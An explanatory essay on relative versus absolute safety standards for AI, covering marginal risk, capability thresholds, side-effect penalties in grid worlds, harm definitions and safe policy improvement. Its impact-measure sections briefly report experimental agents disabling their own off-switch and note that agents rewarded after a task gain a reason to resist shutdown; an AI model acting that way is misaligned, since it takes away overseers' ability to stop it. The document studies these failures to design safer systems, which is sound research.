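# Baseline-relative and absolute standards for judging whether an AI system is safe enough

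## Two ways to say that an AI system is safe enough

Before an AI system goes into use, the company that built it, a regulator, or the hospital or agency that wants to run it has to decide whether it is safe enough. Nearly every rule for deciding this takes one of two forms, which can lead to opposite decisions about the same system. Under a relative standard, a system is safe enough if its risk is no greater than that of something else, such as the staff it would replace or a rival's product. Under an absolute standard, its risk must be below a fixed limit, regardless of the alternatives.

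European railway law accepts both approaches. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) allows a company to justify a significant change to a railway by comparison with a similar part of the railway or by an explicit estimate of the risk. A third option is to follow a recognised code of practice.

The choice between a baseline-relative and an absolute standard comes up in four areas of AI. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns a decision rule by trial and error, an engineer can require a new rule to do no worse than the current one, or to keep its expected harm below a fixed limit. In work on impact measures, which penalise an AI agent for side effects on its surroundings, the designer must choose what state of the world to measure those effects against and how much effect to allow. Regulators of self-driving vehicles and medical software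 can compare the product with a human driver or doctor, or set a maximum failure rate. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, can assess how much risk a new model adds to existing risks, or the total risk after its release.

### The terms and the two inequalities

Both standards need a measure of risk. The railway regulation defines risk as how often harmful accidents happen together with how severe the harm is, and safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems continuously, puts frequency and severity into one number, the expected magnitude of harm. If the possible harms have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and severities s₁, s₂ and so on, then

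R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of size 1,000 therefore counts the same as a certain harm of size 1. The number applies to a system in a particular use. As *CENTRY* points out, the risk may change when the data, the computing resources or the conditions of deployment change, even if the model stays the same. So R(new) is the risk of the new system as someone proposes to run it.

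The baseline is the policy, system, person or state of the world that serves as the comparison. The margin, m, is how much worse than the baseline a system may be and still pass. T is a limit that does not depend on any comparison made at the time of the decision. In symbols:

Relative standard: R(new) ≤ R(baseline) + m

Absolute standard: R(new) ≤ T

If the margin m is 0, the relative standard requires the system to be no worse than the baseline, and if m is negative, it requires an improvement. Stating the margin in the same units as the risk is safest, because the increase that a percentage allows depends on the baseline. A margin of 10 per cent allows four extra errors if the baseline makes 40, but only half an error if it makes five.

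*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework for assessing AI systems that take over an existing process, defines marginal risk as R(new) − R(baseline). A relative standard caps marginal risk at m. Absolute risk is the total, R(new). When a new process replaces an old one, R(baseline) is the risk of the old process. A chatbot released to the public replaces nothing, because search engines, textbooks and other chatbots remain available. R(baseline) is then the risk in a world without the new model, and R(new) is the risk in the same world with it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows this pattern. Its analysts use historical frequencies and case studies to estimate how each step of a harmful scenario would go without large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and then estimate how much risk the models add.

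A single number cannot always capture a system's risk. Chen and colleagues treat risk as a list of components, including safety, security, fairness, privacy and cost. One system is then better than another only if it is no worse on any of the chosen dimensions and strictly better on at least one. An AI that makes fewer mistakes than a clerk but sometimes leaks personal data is neither better nor worse than the clerk until someone decides how many mistakes are as bad as one leak. Absolute standards have the same problem. A regulator can set a separate limit for each kind of harm, but must still decide whether exceeding one limit makes the whole system unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes this as unclear for frontier models.

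### An example with one kind of error

Suppose the staff of a benefits office make 40 serious errors in every 10,000 cases. An AI system that could do their work makes 35, and the legal limit is 10. The AI passes a relative test with no margin because it makes fewer errors than the staff, but it fails the absolute test because it exceeds the limit. A manager who goes by the limit rejects the AI, and if nothing else changes, the office keeps making 40 errors in every 10,000 cases.

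Now suppose the staff make five errors per 10,000 cases and the AI makes eight, with the limit still at 10. The AI fails the relative test but passes the absolute one. A manager who goes by the limit can legally adopt it, and the office will then make three more errors per 10,000 cases than before.

Both managers calculated correctly. Someone who favours the relative standard can argue that five more people per 10,000 get a wrong decision because the first manager refused the AI. Someone who favours the absolute standard can reply that 35 wrong decisions are too many, whether the staff or the AI makes them, and that the staff's 40 were already a reason to act.

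### When the two standards are the same

When R(baseline) is known and fixed, the two inequalities accept exactly the same systems if T = R(baseline) + m, so a dispute over which to use is a dispute about where to set the limit. In an office whose staff make 40 errors, a "no worse" rule (m = 0) is a limit of 40. Any limit can likewise be written as a margin, m = T − R(baseline). A limit of 10 is a margin of −30 in that office and +5 in an office whose staff make five errors.

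AI developers have used a rule that is relative in form but can work as an absolute limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reported in 2025 that Anthropic measured the risk of its models before safeguards against a 2023 baseline. The level of risk in 2023 will not change, so once somebody has estimated it, the limit is fixed.

The form of the rule starts to matter when the baseline is unknown, badly chosen, harmful or moving.

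The translation is impossible when the baseline risk is unknown, because there is no value for R(baseline) to put into the formula. Chen and colleagues observe that organisations rarely measure the risk of their existing processes and accept them because nothing has gone badly wrong or because nothing better is available. In the organisation they describe, two people score each application, and a third is called in if the scores are too far apart. The organisation wanted to replace one of the two with a language model, but it had no record of which past decisions had been right. So the team had the model score each application ten times to test its consistency, and checked how far it agreed with the human reviewers. The model was consistent, but it generally agreed with the humans less than they agreed with each other.

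Chen and colleagues conclude from difficulties like these that fixed limits are "rarely workable in practice" and that evaluators should measure differences. This is a fair point about cost and feasibility, but they measured a difference in behaviour, which doesn't establish correctness, since a reviewer can give the same wrong score ten times. They also assumed that the human arrangement carried a tolerable risk, which a fixed limit would have tested. Most evaluations of frontier models still fail to make even systematic comparisons with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download and run.

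*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline in the usual sense, because without the AI there is nothing to lose control of. If R(baseline) is zero, the relative rule becomes R(new) ≤ m, so the margin m is an absolute limit on risk.

A baseline can also be accurate and still be the wrong comparison. The AI with 35 errors beats an office average of 40. But if the cases would otherwise go to experienced staff, who make only 20, the baseline should be 20, and the AI does not meet it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes possible baselines for frontier models, which include human performance, the world at an earlier date, the developer's own last model and a competitor's model.

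A harmful baseline is one that has been measured properly and matched to the right cases, but involves more damage than people should accept. The formula still gives T = 40, a number few legislators would choose if they were starting from scratch. The railway regulation addresses this problem by defining the "reference system" in a comparison as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". A railway company that argues by comparison therefore relies on an earlier judgement that the reference system was itself safe enough. Without such a condition, a comparison can be used to justify almost anything. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

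Baseline drift occurs when the comparison changes over time, so that the same rule permits a different level of risk. It can tighten a standard, as when the staff improve from 40 errors to 20 and the AI with 35 no longer passes. It can also loosen one. If the baseline is whatever is already on the market, and that worsens from five errors to 15, a system with 12 errors will now pass. An absolute limit of 10 errors would reject that system both before and after the change. For language models, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, which stays fixed, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available and so shifts as developers release new ones.

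### Risk per use and total risk

All the figures so far are rates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which drew on a review of limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries, advises regulators and companies to decide which type of risk a limit refers to before deciding how much of it is acceptable. For example, a limit on risk per use does not by itself limit total risk, which also depends on how often the system is used.

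An AI system is often cheaper and faster than the people it replaces, so an organisation will tend to use it for more cases. Suppose staff handled 10,000 cases a year and made 40 errors. If the AI system handles 100,000 cases a year at 35 errors per 10,000, it makes 350 errors. The number of errors rises almost ninefold even though the error rate falls.

Whether that is a change for the worse depends on what would have happened to the other 90,000 cases without the AI. If staff in other offices would have decided them at the old error rate, there would have been 400 errors in total, and the AI prevents 50. If nobody would have decided them, the AI adds 310 errors, which have to be weighed against the benefits of the extra decisions. A comparison of totals therefore needs a baseline for the number of cases decided as well as for the error rate.

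Fixed limits have the same ambiguity. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour, and a British nuclear rule that treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Neither rule caps the national total, so ten times as much flying or ten times as many plants at the permitted rate would bring ten times the total risk. To hold the benefits system to 40 errors a year across 100,000 cases, the legislature would need a limit of four per 10,000, a tenth of the staff's error rate.

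Williams and colleagues point out that harm from bad health advice is likely to grow with the number of people who use a chatbot, so a developer whose chatbot is no more harmful per conversation than a competitor's can still add to the total harm.

### Standard, evidence and capability

A standard sets out what must be true of a system. Evidence is used to show that it is true, and can be inadequate under either kind of standard. The railway regulation has separate terms for the two. "Risk analysis" means finding hazards and estimating the risk, and "risk evaluation" means using that analysis to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

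Suppose the AI at the benefits office made its 35 errors in a single trial of 10,000 cases. The count would vary by chance from one trial to the next, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 24 to 49 per 10,000. The trial is enough to show that the AI exceeds a limit of 10, but not that it is better than staff who make 40. To narrow the interval enough for that, the office would need a trial of more than 50,000 cases, even if it knew the staff's own error rate exactly. A relative standard may be easier to meet than an absolute one, but meeting it can still be hard to demonstrate when the two error rates being compared are close.

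Frontier AI developers mostly use a third approach, the capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a developer must take further precautions. The Frontier Model Forum quotes Meta's example of "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario that could lead to a biological weapon. Such a threshold describes what a model can do, but how much harm follows also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get past its safeguards, what else they need, and who might stop them. The same model therefore poses a very different level of risk if only twenty vetted laboratories can use it than if anyone can download it for free.

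The forum's account of safety frameworks, which are developers' policies on which dangers they test for and how they respond, reflects this gap. It separates "enabling capability thresholds", which trigger closer scrutiny, from the later judgement of whether the model is acceptable to deploy with its safeguards in place. In practice the distinction is less clear. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers most often use capability as a stand-in for risk and tend to neglect outside factors such as who the likely attackers are. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that company thresholds often don't specify whether they concern the model's raw ability or its ability in given circumstances, such as when a novice or an expert uses it to attack a well-defended target.

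A capability threshold can be relative or absolute in form. "PhD level proficiency" is a fixed threshold. Amazon's framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, uses a relative one, "uplift" (help with a harmful task) "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools", which rises as those tools improve. Even a fixed threshold is not an absolute standard of risk, because a model below it could do great harm in some other way, and a model above it could do very little harm if it is well guarded.

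## What a system should be compared with: baselines in impact measures and definitions of harm

Applying a relative standard requires defining a baseline. Researchers who work on impact measures have had to do this more precisely than most people, because they write the baseline into the reward of a learning program, and the program tends to exploit any loopholes in the definition. Philosophers who define harm have run into many of the same difficulties, since harming people usually means leaving them worse off than in some baseline situation.

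An impact measure is a penalty that discourages an AI agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. A designer can easily reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, but cannot list everything the robot should leave alone on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty from the reward for the task:

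total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, and r is the reward for the task. The baseline state is s′, the function d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. If a vase stands on the shortest path, a moderate β is enough to make the agent walk round it, because the detour adds little time. An agent that has to make an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however large the reward.

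The penalty's weight, β, serves as a margin. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that for the right β, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the task reward under a cap on deviation. But deviation is not the same as risk. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that researchers on side effects use the baseline to measure change and restrain behaviour, not as a level of performance to compare against. Their penalties can therefore apply to improvements, whereas a relative standard never rejects a system for being safer than the baseline.

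### Three baselines

Suppose a household robot starts work at nine o'clock and it is now ten.

The starting-state baseline is s′ₜ = s₀, the house as it was at nine.

The inaction baseline is s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the house as it would be at ten if the robot had done nothing since nine. In that state, the clocks have moved on and the family has eaten breakfast. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as a special action with the same effect as the robot being off for that step. An earlier definition, by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, uses the world as it would be if nobody had ever switched the system on. The two baselines can differ because a robot standing idle in the kitchen may still change what people do there.

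The stepwise inaction baseline, s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, is the house as it would be if the robot had taken all its earlier actions but skipped its latest one. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They observe that each baseline carries an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that the world was already in good order. One who uses inaction assumes that it would have stayed in good order, or reached it, without the agent. The stepwise version allows for people who keep adjusting to what the agent does.

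### Measuring the deviation

One way to measure deviation is by how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let reach(x; y) be the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y under the best available policy, and γ is 1 or slightly less. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The simplest penalty is 1 − reach(sₜ; s′ₜ), where sₜ is the current state and s′ₜ is the baseline state. But this penalty is at its maximum after the first irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase can break 99 more without increasing it.

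Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability, the average loss of access to all the possible states of the world:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(reach(s′ₜ; s) − reach(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all states and |S| is the number of states. In a world of 100 states with γ = 1, an action that makes five of them permanently unreachable has a penalty of 0.05, and one that makes 50 unreachable has a penalty of 0.5.

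Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, counts goals where relative reachability counts states. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect under some other goal i if it took action a in state s, with later rewards discounted, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ is the weight, like β above. The extra goals can be random. In small grid worlds five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, which Turner and colleagues take as evidence that abilities go together: a broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves the vase, including the one the designer forgot to write down. Dividing by the total ability also gives λ a fixed scale. If finishing the task ends the episode, the agent gives up all its other goals, the fraction equals 1, and a task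 worth 1 brings in 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finishes.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, because doing so makes the agent better able to pursue nearly every goal.

### The sushi, the vase and the open door

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid worlds, on a scale from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the best possible. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer while the agent walks to a goal elsewhere. Under the starting-state baseline, the customer's meal counts as damage because no later action can bring the sushi back. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. This is interference, which means stopping a change that other people or natural processes would have made. Agents using relative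 reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline scored 0, worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty. Both inaction baselines gave nearly perfect scores, because the customer also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing.

Another belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so every step with an intact vase after the rescue counts as a deviation. If the penalty is one point per step and 18 steps remain, the agent can avoid most of the 18-point penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. Undoing one's own earlier effects like this is called offsetting. Agents with discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline scored 0, against 0.98 for an agent without a penalty. The undiscounted version avoided offsetting because lifting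 a vase is reversible and so carries no penalty. The stepwise baseline avoided it under every measure because it compares the rescue with inaction only once, when the agent earns the reward, and then treats the intact vase as part of the baseline.

Because the stepwise baseline leaves out only the agent's latest action, it can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact just after the drop. By the time it hits the ground, skipping the latest action would not have saved it, so the stepwise baseline also includes the broken vase. The usual remedy is to simulate the future twice, from the actual state and from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in both, and compare the results. Turner and colleagues compared them at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all later steps, so even a very late effect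 adds to the total.

Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) showed that simulation does not fully repair the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase in the hall if the door stays open. When the agent opens the door, the simulation predicts the broken vase and the agent incurs the penalty. From then on, the stepwise baseline includes the open door, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. Under the inaction baseline, the agent never left and the vase is still standing, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it.

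Each baseline fails one of the three cases. The table uses relative reachability with discounting, and simulated futures for the stepwise baseline. The starting-state entry for the door follows from the set-up, in which the vase starts intact.

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fails: takes the sushi | Passes | Passes |
| Inaction | Passes | Fails: puts the vase back | Passes |
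| Stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes | Fails: leaves the door open |

Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, so a good baseline would have to allow some offsetting and prevent the rest. Krakovna and colleagues recommended returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent the bad kind, by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is safe and not just for picking it up. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks have no single finished state, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues suggest protecting the causal consequences of the goal while letting the agent undo everything else, but that requires a causal model of the environment and a clear goal state.

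### Results in larger tests

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues also tested the baseline's effect separately. Its agents earned extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In one version, a filter counted only tasks that would also have been achievable had the agent done nothing. The agent took the sushi once per episode without this filter and never with it. When a neural network estimated the extra reward, the agent took the sushi 0.64 times per episode without the filter and 0.05 times with it. The filter made no difference in the worlds that tested for ordinary side effects, such as breaking a vase in the agent's path. In the vase world, the network version caused 0.12 side effects per episode with or without the filter, compared with 1 for an agent with no extra reward.

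Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, four from earlier research and one of their own. With the stepwise baseline and simulated futures, AUP passed the test in all five. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent blocked a pallet already on its way to a person and disabled its own off-switch. With the inaction baseline, it rescued a vase from a belt and then put it back.

Grid worlds with a few dozen states are a weak test of impact measures. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. The agent earned points for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and its reward did not depend on the green patterns around it. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those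 that would have been there if the world had evolved naturally. They thus trained the agent with the stepwise baseline and judged it by an inaction baseline. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Somewhat higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
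| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

For comparison, the researchers trained another agent with a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. In the three tasks where the surroundings did not change on their own, it kept side effects low, and in two of them it did better than AUP, though it earned less reward. In the task with random new cells, it wandered and usually earned no reward. This agent differed from AUP in its deviation measure as well as its baseline, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline, but the results fit the sushi case in suggesting that a starting state works as a baseline only while nothing else is changing.

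### When doing nothing is dangerous

The inaction baselines suit a cleaning robot, which can stop at any moment without hurting anyone. But if an agent driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash, and the stepwise baseline then compares every decision with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noticed in 2018 that, on a winding road, the agent therefore receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. AUP penalises any difference from inaction, and a car that stays on the road differs a great deal from a wreck, so it penalises the agent most for the steering that keeps its passengers alive. Lindner and colleagues point out that comparing with inaction from the start doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver at speed, because the car was already moving in the starting state.

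Researchers disagree about what the baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say it should be a safe policy, one that harms neither the surroundings nor the system. Krakovna and colleagues say in their 2020 paper that it should represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe. They argue that a bad default outcome is not the agent's doing, and that filtering out such outcomes keeps the agent from interfering with other people's lives.

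The argument is sound for a bystander, such as the agent passing the sushi belt, which is not responsible for the customer's dinner. But a driver who lets go of the wheel causes the crash that follows, and the passengers are in danger only because they relied on the driver. The designer of a system already in control therefore needs to compare it with a competent alternative, such as "keep following the road", rather than with inaction. In reinforcement learning, such an alternative is called the baseline policy. Krakovna and colleagues suggested this kind of baseline in 2018 and added that it is hard to define without reference to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues propose writing a safe policy from expert knowledge where that is feasible. In both cases, somebody has to judge that the baseline is safe enough before comparing anything with it, as the European railway regulation requires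 for its reference systems.

### Chaotic surroundings, harmless changes and the choice of weight

Even with a well-chosen baseline, a penalty on deviation has trouble distinguishing damage from harmless change. In a chaotic environment, any movement can alter the weather some weeks later. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent able to predict such effects would incur a large penalty for every action and so might do nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight so that the agent acts, the penalty can fail to prevent serious damage. Better prediction makes this problem worse, although an agent needs good prediction to avoid side effects.

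One proposal is to compare probabilities instead of single histories, such as the probability of a hurricane given the agent's actions and its probability under the baseline. That would average out most of the noise. Yet Krakovna and colleagues give an example in which comparing probabilities is not enough. A person who walks into a room knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should leave that person alone and also avoid breaking the vase in the other nine cases. If only the probabilities count, an agent that always stops the person and then breaks the vase itself one time in ten matches the baseline. Ruling this out requires comparing the agent with what would have happened on that particular occasion, which is possible in a simulator that can replay events but not in the real world.

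Lindner and colleagues also describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It will choose a reaction that gives off a little poison over one that gives off a lot of oxygen, and changing the weight of the penalty doesn't correct this. A controller that found a free way to capture carbon dioxide would have a reason not to use it. The designer has to specify which changes are bad, which an impact measure was meant to make unnecessary. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) proposes a method that keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only changes for the worse, based on the agent's estimates of how valuable different states are. The method therefore depends on those estimates being right.

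The penalty's weight, λ, is hard to choose. Turner and colleagues thought in 2019 that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent became useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be narrow, so a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to causing damage. In SafeLife, raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method that adjusts λ while the system is running and guarantees a bound on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The penalty is still relative, since the system measures each action against a default action, but it is used to meet an absolute standard, the bound on that rate. The method also requires a way to recognise undesirable outcomes when they occur.

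### Worse off than what?

Definitions of harm need a baseline for people, and the candidates are similar to those for robots. One is the person's earlier condition. If a doctor slows a fatal disease, the patient is worse off in June than in January, but the treatment did not harm them. This is the sushi problem again, because whoever was present is held responsible for a change that was coming anyway. Because of such counterexamples, few philosophers take this account seriously. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) defends the account against these counterexamples, argues that it is more plausible than its main rival, and combines it with the view that being badly off can be a harm without any comparison.

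That rival is the counterfactual account, which compares the person with how things would otherwise have gone. *Harm* (Hanna 2015) gives a version in which an event is harmful overall if the person is better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur. The account handles the slow disease correctly, but it counts too many people as having harmed someone. For example, if Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, the account implies that he has harmed Robin, because Robin would have been better off with the clubs.

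The natural fix is to compare Robin's outcome with what he was owed. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, note that nothing in the story entitles Robin to golf clubs. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought his loyal caddy Robin a set at the start of every season, it would be reasonable to say that Robin was harmed. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip has lost expected income in the United States but has only missed a bonus in parts of Europe. Only the baseline differs between the two cases. An AI system's designers would have to get such expectations from custom, contract or law, because data about outcomes do not contain them, however much is collected.

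### Harm that an average conceals

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula that a machine can use. They replaced "if the event had not occurred" with a default action chosen by the analyst. Suppose that after the agent's action a person has utility U, a number for how well off they are. Let U* be the utility the same person would have had under the default action. Given what actually happened, the harm is the expected value of max(0, U* − U) and the benefit is the expected value of max(0, U − U*). The action's average utility minus the default's equals expected benefit minus expected harm.

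Their example has two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. The first cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Survival is the same, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it. Compared with no treatment:

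| | Survival | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second treatment | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two treatments have the same marginal risk, so they rate equally under a relative standard for average mortality. The same applies to the benefits office, where an AI that makes 35 errors per 10,000 cases does better than staff who make 40, but its errors may affect people whom the staff would have treated correctly. Whether this matters is a moral question. Someone who cares only about the number of mistakes will say it doesn't, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer the first treatment.

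The distinction can affect decisions with little loss of benefit. Using a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole fitted to data from randomised trials, Richens and colleagues found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one would cut expected harm by 90 per cent and the treatment's effect by only 2 per cent.

A limit on counterfactual harm is a useful way to combine the two kinds of standard, since it measures harm relative to a baseline but caps it at a fixed number. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies such a limit to software that narrows an expert's choice to a short list of answers. The baseline is the expert working alone, so the software does harm only in cases where the expert would have been right without it but goes wrong with it. The user sets a maximum for the average harm, and the method looks for settings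 that stay below it.

The evidence for such a limit is harder to get than an error rate. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, and Richens and colleagues stress that outcome statistics alone do not show how many of those who died would otherwise have lived. Without a causal model, an analyst can only put bounds on the harm. It is also hard to find out how much harm an AI system itself expects. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that an outside observer can infer only approximately how much harm a system believes its decision would do, relative to a default.

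### A second cause of the same damage

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so by the counterfactual account Alice did not harm him. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have done the same damage. Alice's marginal risk is zero, since Bob's loss is certain with or without her. A company can likewise claim that its product adds no marginal risk if its competitors would release an equally dangerous one.

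Almost everyone thinks that Alice harmed Bob. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, reports that the preemption problem has led some philosophers to suggest giving up the concept of harm, and defends a version of the counterfactual account intended to solve it. The formal definitions for AI instead hold part of the world fixed. Richens and colleagues keep the fact that Eve stole nothing, remove Alice's theft, and find that Bob still has his clubs. They call the harm measured this way the direct harm of Alice's action, as opposed to the total harm, which includes her effect on Eve.

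Richens and colleagues do not treat direct harm as the right measure in every case. Suppose Alice steals one dollar from Bob and thereby prevents Eve from stealing two. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Many would say that Alice did not harm Bob, all things considered. Because the two stories have the same causal structure, Richens and colleagues conclude that the analyst must choose direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. The formula doesn't determine which measure to use, so two analysts with the same data can reach opposite verdicts.

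Beckers and colleagues object to this freedom and propose a single test. An action harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse than some alternative outcome and below a default level of utility, d. To decide what caused what, they too allow some facts to be held at their actual values. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived if he had not had the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. The definition has an absolute part, the level d, as well as a comparative one. It therefore avoids a problem with using a default action as the baseline. If a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a severe and very rare allergic reaction, a comparison with following the guidelines yields no harm, because that is what the doctor did.

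Richens and colleagues answer that the analyst should then compare the drug with no drug, and they offer a counterexample. A soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer harmed the soldier by the definition of Beckers and colleagues. In reality, the soldier would have died either way. Holding such facts fixed gives the right answer for Batman but a doubtful one here, which is a good reason not to build it into a single automatic test for every case.

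Beckers and colleagues apply their definition of harm to a self-driving car that, travelling at speed, finds a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. The manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob. He is injured, but less badly than he would have been in a collision. If the car's only options were hitting the fence and doing nothing, it harmed Bob but spared him something worse, and the manufacturer can say that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him, and that he would then have swerved round the obstacle and escaped unhurt. If the model includes this third option and Bob is right about his driving, the car harmed him and the manufacturer can't use that justification.

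Their medical example has the same difficulty. An AI system is more accurate than human doctors overall but misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy available, and that the death should be compared only with outcomes possible under that policy. Both sides can agree on the system's accuracy and still disagree about whether it harmed the patient.

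## Guarantees in reinforcement learning: no worse than an existing policy, or below a fixed cost

A hospital that wants software to recommend drug doses usually cannot let the software experiment on patients. It can provide records of each patient's condition, the dose the doctor chose and what happened next. Offline reinforcement learning searches for a better policy using only such records. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The baseline policy is the one that produced the records, which here is the doctors' practice.

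The relative standard in this setting has the name safe policy improvement. Let ρ(π) be the return of policy π, which is its expected total reward with later rewards discounted. A method must produce a new policy π such that

Pr[ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here π_b is the baseline policy, ζ is the margin and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the new policy falls short of the baseline by more than ζ. A company that uses each new policy as the next baseline could lose up to ζ every time. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) uses "safe" to mean that a policy is guaranteed to improve on the baseline, regardless of how much harm the baseline does.

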